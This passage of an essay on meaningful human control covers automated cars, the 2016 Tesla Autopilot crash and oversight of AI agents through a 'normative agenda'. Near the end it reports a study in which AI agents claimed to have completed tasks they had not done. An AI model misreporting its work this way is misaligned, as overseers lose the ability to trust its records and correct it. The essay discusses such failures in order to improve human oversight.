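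Kozlovski distinguishes underdetermination, in which a comparison produces neither a winner nor a tie, from the lack of a common unit of measurement. People can often compare things that they cannot measure. There is no unit of justice, for example, yet anyone can see that an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas.

He then imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages, poor conditions or extended service. Commanders have responded to mutinies with everything from negotiation to executions. The officer in charge has to consider what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to think that a computer could give each factor a precise weight, call it a proximity value and calculate the best response. He argues that more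 information or computing power would not help, because several responses are valid and no calculation can show that one of them is best.

The example is evidence against a numerical reading of the scale, in which a reason's proximity value is a score for how much it matters. Kozlovski thinks rule 2 supports this reading because a system must measure reasons against one another to find the most proximal one. But the system only needs to know the order of the reasons, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's relative scale provides.

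Much of Kozlovski's argument still holds after this correction. If proximity does not measure strength, a rule based on proximity can pick a winner without showing that the winner is the better option. An army could decide that standing regulations always prevail over an officer's plans. That policy would settle how the officer should respond to the mutiny, but the reasons for and against leniency would be as inconclusive as before. The scale helps even less with conflicts between justice and expedience, or between deterrence and reconciliation, because all four are general aims at the distal end, with no obvious order of distance among them.

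Kozlovski also sees a hint of his problem in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's remark that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. But disagreement is different from underdetermination, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer, and someone deciding alone can still face an underdetermined choice.

He describes two ways of choosing when reasons don't settle the matter, without endorsing either. One is to make a vague comparison precise by arbitrarily selecting one of the legitimate ways to understand it. The other, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is to commit oneself to an option, which she thinks can create a new reason for it. He also suggests that a system could detect such cases and refer them to a human. That would suit the officer, who has time to think, better than a driver closing on a cyclist.

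For cars, a commitment made in advance looks more practical. A legislature could decide that automated cars must wait behind cyclists at a double yellow line, even if the arguments for waiting and for overtaking were inconclusive. There would then be a new reason for the cars to wait. This would justify giving that law priority, but it would not show that distal reasons deserve priority in general.

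### Limiting the reasons in advance

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a moral operational design domain, which would also reduce conflicts by giving the car fewer reasons to weigh. They illustrate the difference between technical and moral limits with a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use only for nails. For an automated car, the domain could include safety, shorter journeys and greater independence for older people.

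Designers would identify the relevant reasons through research, interviews and workshops with the people affected, and then build in constraints that keep the system inside the domain. Some constraints have precedents, such as geofencing, which keeps a vehicle within a mapped area, and flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard moral limits as the hardest to enforce, because engineers cannot easily quantify them and people disagree about them.

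The proposal works best for reasons that a car should never respond to, such as the gambler's motives for his trip. It works less well when reasons inside the domain conflict, as safety and shorter journeys do whenever a car comes up behind a cyclist. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge such tensions, and Kozlovski adds that the reasons inside the domain may not be enough to determine the choice.

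Drawing the boundary can also decide a conflict without appearing to. John's car takes him home if the designers leave duties of rescue out of the domain, but it may stop if they include them. The people who draw the boundary therefore have to defend it with the same arguments they would need to rank the two reasons openly.

Because the boundary will remain blurred, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people, not the AI, to decide whether and when a system should depart from it. John's car does nearly the opposite, because it disconnects the wheel and pedals from the only person on board. A designer who wanted both a binding duty of rescue and a human decision about exceptions would have to give that decision to someone else, such as a remote operator. Otherwise the car would have to let John drive past, and he would be responsible for that choice.

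## Checking whether a system responds to the reasons

Once people agree on the reasons a car should respond to, someone has to check whether it does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied their scale to a fatal crash involving a Tesla. The driver's reasons were easy to state, since he obviously did not want to hit anything.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a Florida highway with a 65 mph limit when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. He was using Tesla's Autopilot, which controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane. Autopilot was a "Level 2" system, so the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

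Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that the car responded well to the driver's proximal intentions. The car would have turned if he had turned the wheel, and it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that more distal reason. It did not detect the lorry, or that he was in no position to step in. In their account, he had failed to react to repeated requests to stay alert, and a car designed to serve his plan would then have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

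*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a different account of the warnings. The car had a procedure for an unresponsive driver. It displayed a message, sounded a chime, sounded a louder chime and then displayed a final message. If the driver still did nothing, it braked to a halt in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. But touching the wheel restarted the sequence. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, the car displayed the first message seven times and went on to the first chime six times, but it never reached the louder chime. It detected the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. He evidently reacted to the warnings, but only enough to reset them. His last input, raising the cruising speed to 74 mph, came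 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact.

The 2020 paper also says that the sensors failed to recognise the lorry, which suggests a malfunction. However, the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. Its collision warning and emergency braking were designed to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane.

These corrections change the explanation of what went wrong, but not the conclusion. The car could stop for an unresponsive driver, but it measured his attention by the force of his hands on the wheel. The NTSB called this a poor proxy for attention, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The wolf classifier had the same kind of flaw because it relied on snow.

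The car also failed to respond to one of its manufacturer's reasons. Tesla wrote in the manual that the steering function was for roads that traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The car could identify the type of road, yet it let the driver use the function on a highway where lorries could turn across his lane. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build vehicles that restrict such functions to the conditions they were designed for.

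In September 2016 Tesla updated the software so that, at speeds above 45 mph with no vehicle ahead, the first warning came after two minutes without hands on the wheel. If the driver's last input had restarted the two-minute count, the warning would still have come too late. But the update also made the system switch off the steering function after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. A driver who received seven warnings on one trip would probably have lost the function before he reached the lorry. Counting warnings over a whole trip is a better test of whether a driver is supervising than any single touch of the wheel.

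### Whether more automation means more control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude from the case that more automation can mean more human control, provided that it makes the system more responsive to the relevant reasons. A car would need better automation, for instance to recognise a crossing lorry, if it were to support its driver's plans as reliably as it responds to his manual control. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio extend the idea to city streets, arguing that people can remain in control while drivers do less of the driving.

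The crash also shows that more automation can reduce control, so the amount of automation is a poor guide to how well a system tracks reasons. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot did so much of the driving that he stopped watching, though it could not drive safely without him. Because the driver is part of the system, improving the automation can make the whole system less responsive to reasons if it makes him less attentive. One obvious remedy, preventing the car from steering itself on unsuitable roads, would have meant less automated driving.

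### Ranking the people involved

A car's behaviour is harder to judge when the people involved want different things. In his dissertation, defended at Delft in June 2026, Suryana tries to build tracking into cars for such situations and to measure it. He begins with the interviews with 18 experts about overtaking a cyclist across a double yellow line. He had invited 35 people. Seven of the 18 worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel.

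He also asked them whose intentions should matter most. One declined, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter, not a trade-off between preferences. The other 17 ranked the three parties as follows:

| Person and intention | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist: a safe distance from the car | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker: car and cyclist keep to their lanes | 5 | 5 | 7 |
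| Passenger: reach the office on time | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Most experts put the cyclist first because cyclists are unprotected. But the car can keep a safe distance either by staying behind or by passing with plenty of room, so this ranking does not settle whether the car should cross the line. That depends more on the policymaker and the passenger, and the experts were divided on how to rank those two. Since nobody put the passenger first, the table implies that ten ranked the policymaker above the passenger and seven did the opposite.

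The experts put safety first and treated obedience to the law as conditional, so Suryana proposes limits on when a car may break a traffic rule. The car must be able to break the rule safely, strict obedience must threaten vulnerable people or collective interests, and breaking the rule must serve the public, not just the people in the car.

Even with these limits, designers would have a good deal of power. Mecacci and colleagues object to cars that copy human rule-breaking because designers, rather than elected legislators, would then decide which laws to relax. They also doubt that cars will soon be able to judge when a breach is justified. Suryana's limits address part of this objection, but someone still has to decide which collective interests are important enough to justify crossing the line.

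The interviews also provided an unplanned test of the scale. Members of the research team independently sorted the experts' reasons into moral, strategic, tactical and operational ones. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. They then settled their differences by discussion. Kappa can be low because a category is rare, as operational reasons seem to have been here. Even so, researchers who knew the theory well often disagreed about where a reason belonged, which is a problem for any measurement that depends on a reason's position on the scale.

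### Scoring a car's possible paths

Suryana's technical proposal adds an evaluation layer to a car's existing planning software, so engineers do not have to design a new controller. The layer scores each path the car could take against each person's reasons. It combines the scores for each person and then across people, accounting for the balance between them. It uses the result to select a path.

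A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how such a method works. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the cyclist's score is the average of two reasons:

| Reason | Stay behind | Overtake across the line |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist: safety | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cyclist: comfort | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Cyclist: average** | **0.6** | **0.7** |
| **Policymaker: lane rules** | **1.0** | **0.2** |
| **Passenger: punctuality** | **0.3** | **0.9** |

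Suppose the designer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.5, the policymaker 0.3 and the passenger 0.2. The totals are:

- Stay behind: (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 1.0) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.66
- Overtake: (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.59

The car stays behind. If the designer swaps the weights of the policymaker and the passenger, the totals become 0.59 for staying behind and 0.66 for overtaking, so the car overtakes. A simple allowance for balance, such as deducting a tenth of the gap between the best-served and worst-served person, would not change the choice, because the gap is 0.7 for both paths and each loses 0.07.

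The outcome therefore depends on the comparison that divided the experts ten to seven. The method's advantage is that a regulator can see which weight decided the outcome and challenge it. But a car can follow its scores perfectly and still fail to track the relevant reasons if the weights are wrong.

The car can also fail to respond to the relevant reasons because of its sensors. One of the propositions Suryana submitted with the dissertation is that tracking must operate in every part of the car's decision-making, from perception to control. A scoring layer cannot steer the car away from a lorry that the car has not detected, however much weight a designer gives to safety.

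### What drivers feel and what the car does

In the dissertation, Suryana also examined whether researchers can observe meaningful human control in use. He conducted two studies of how drivers experience Teslas with partly automated systems. In the first, he used keyword searches to find where users described the system as safe or unsafe and expressed trust or distrust, and related these views to tracking. The second also covered the tracing condition, which concerns what people understand. He found that the two conditions were reflected in drivers' sense of safety, trust and responsibility and in their readiness to intervene, and that these experiences changed with the situation.

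Based on these studies, he also proposes that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, better tracking has a drawback, because a car that rarely does anything its driver dislikes gives her little reason to feel that she is still in charge of it.

Suryana used a driving simulator to compare different ways of sharing control between driver and car. He also compared participants' answers to questions about control with measurements of their behaviour. The measurements captured some aspects of tracking in particular interactions but could not show whether the tracing condition was met.

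If a driver steers left while the automation steers right, a recording shows that the car is not following her intention at that moment. But a driver who knows the system's limits may hold the wheel in exactly the same way as one who believes it can handle anything. The recording would be the same for both, so researchers have to ask the drivers what they understand.

Recordings can also miss failures of tracking. The driver neither steered nor braked in the 1 minute 51 seconds before the Florida crash. A measure of conflict between him and the car would have found none, although the car was heading for a lorry he would have wanted to avoid.

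Drivers' reports of trust are good evidence of how they will use a car, but weak evidence that the car responds to their reasons. A driver who relies too much on a car probably feels that it is doing what he wants, even when it is not. A driver can also make the opposite mistake. When Lucy's car swerves round a wreck she has not seen, she may feel that it is acting against her wishes, although the swerve serves her plan to get home safely.

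A more direct check is to change the reason and see whether the car's behaviour changes. The NTSB reports that the US road safety regulator did something like this after the crash. It tested the emergency braking of a Tesla Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track. The Tesla avoided a collision in most tests where it approached another vehicle from behind, but neither car responded effectively when a vehicle crossed its path. The tests revealed a weakness that an uneventful drive would not have shown, and they did not depend on anyone's impressions.

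Suryana concludes that meaningful human control is an observable property of the interaction between people and automation, if researchers combine drivers' reports with objective data. This is reasonable for the driver's part in that interaction, but a car must also respond to the reasons of cyclists and lawmakers, and the condition covers situations that may never arise during a study. He seems to accept that the evidence will always be partial, since he predicts in another proposition that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

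### AI agents that take many small actions

When a car fails to follow a distal reason, the result may be a visible crash, but an AI agent's failure may be spread over hundreds of decisions that each look harmless. Baum and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. When it declines a meeting, it has a good local reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, a pattern the head of the group would reject if she saw it.

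Even a count of the refusals could mislead her. Suppose that in one week the agent declines 8 of 40 requests from journalists and collaborators and 7 of 10 from students. Students account for fewer than half of the refusals, but the agent declines 70% of their requests and only 20% of the others. She has to compare rates across the whole week to notice this.

She could approve every action in advance, but then she would gain little from having an agent. Occasional reviews of its overall results would leave it free to work, but Baum and colleagues consider them too coarse to convey what she cares about. They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, which would set out four things:

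- the purposes of the work and their order of priority;
- what the agent may and may not do;
- the commitments and values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case;
- the conditions in which it must refer a matter to a person.

The agent works within this agenda, and she then checks the record for patterns and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues do not expect the first version to be complete. She may not realise that she left out mentoring until she sees how many students the agent has turned away. She might then add that supervision takes priority over press interviews, and that the agent must consult her before it refuses the same student twice. The second rule would work like Tesla's limit of three warnings, because it responds to a series of events that look unimportant individually.

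The agenda also helps show where a failure occurred. If she left mentoring out, she specified the task badly. If she included it but the software could not carry it out, the provider must answer for that. If the records showed the pattern and she did not read them, her inspection was at fault. Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for harm within her role even when her agenda was sound, though she may have a good answer and deserve no blame.

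Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could produce agendas and inspection records that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. It also takes time, which a busy head of a research group may not have. Inspection also depends on reliable records, and Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. An inspector who relied on the agent's account would miss such failures, so she would also need records that the agent does not write, such as the calendar itself. Baum and colleagues think that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if developers cannot yet build ones that people can oversee in this way.

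Baum and colleagues argue for the agenda on philosophical grounds and report no test of it. Under their definition of tracking, the agent's behaviour must change when the agenda does. To test this, researchers could give an agent the same week of requests twice, with and without a clause about supervision in the agenda, and compare how often it turned students away.
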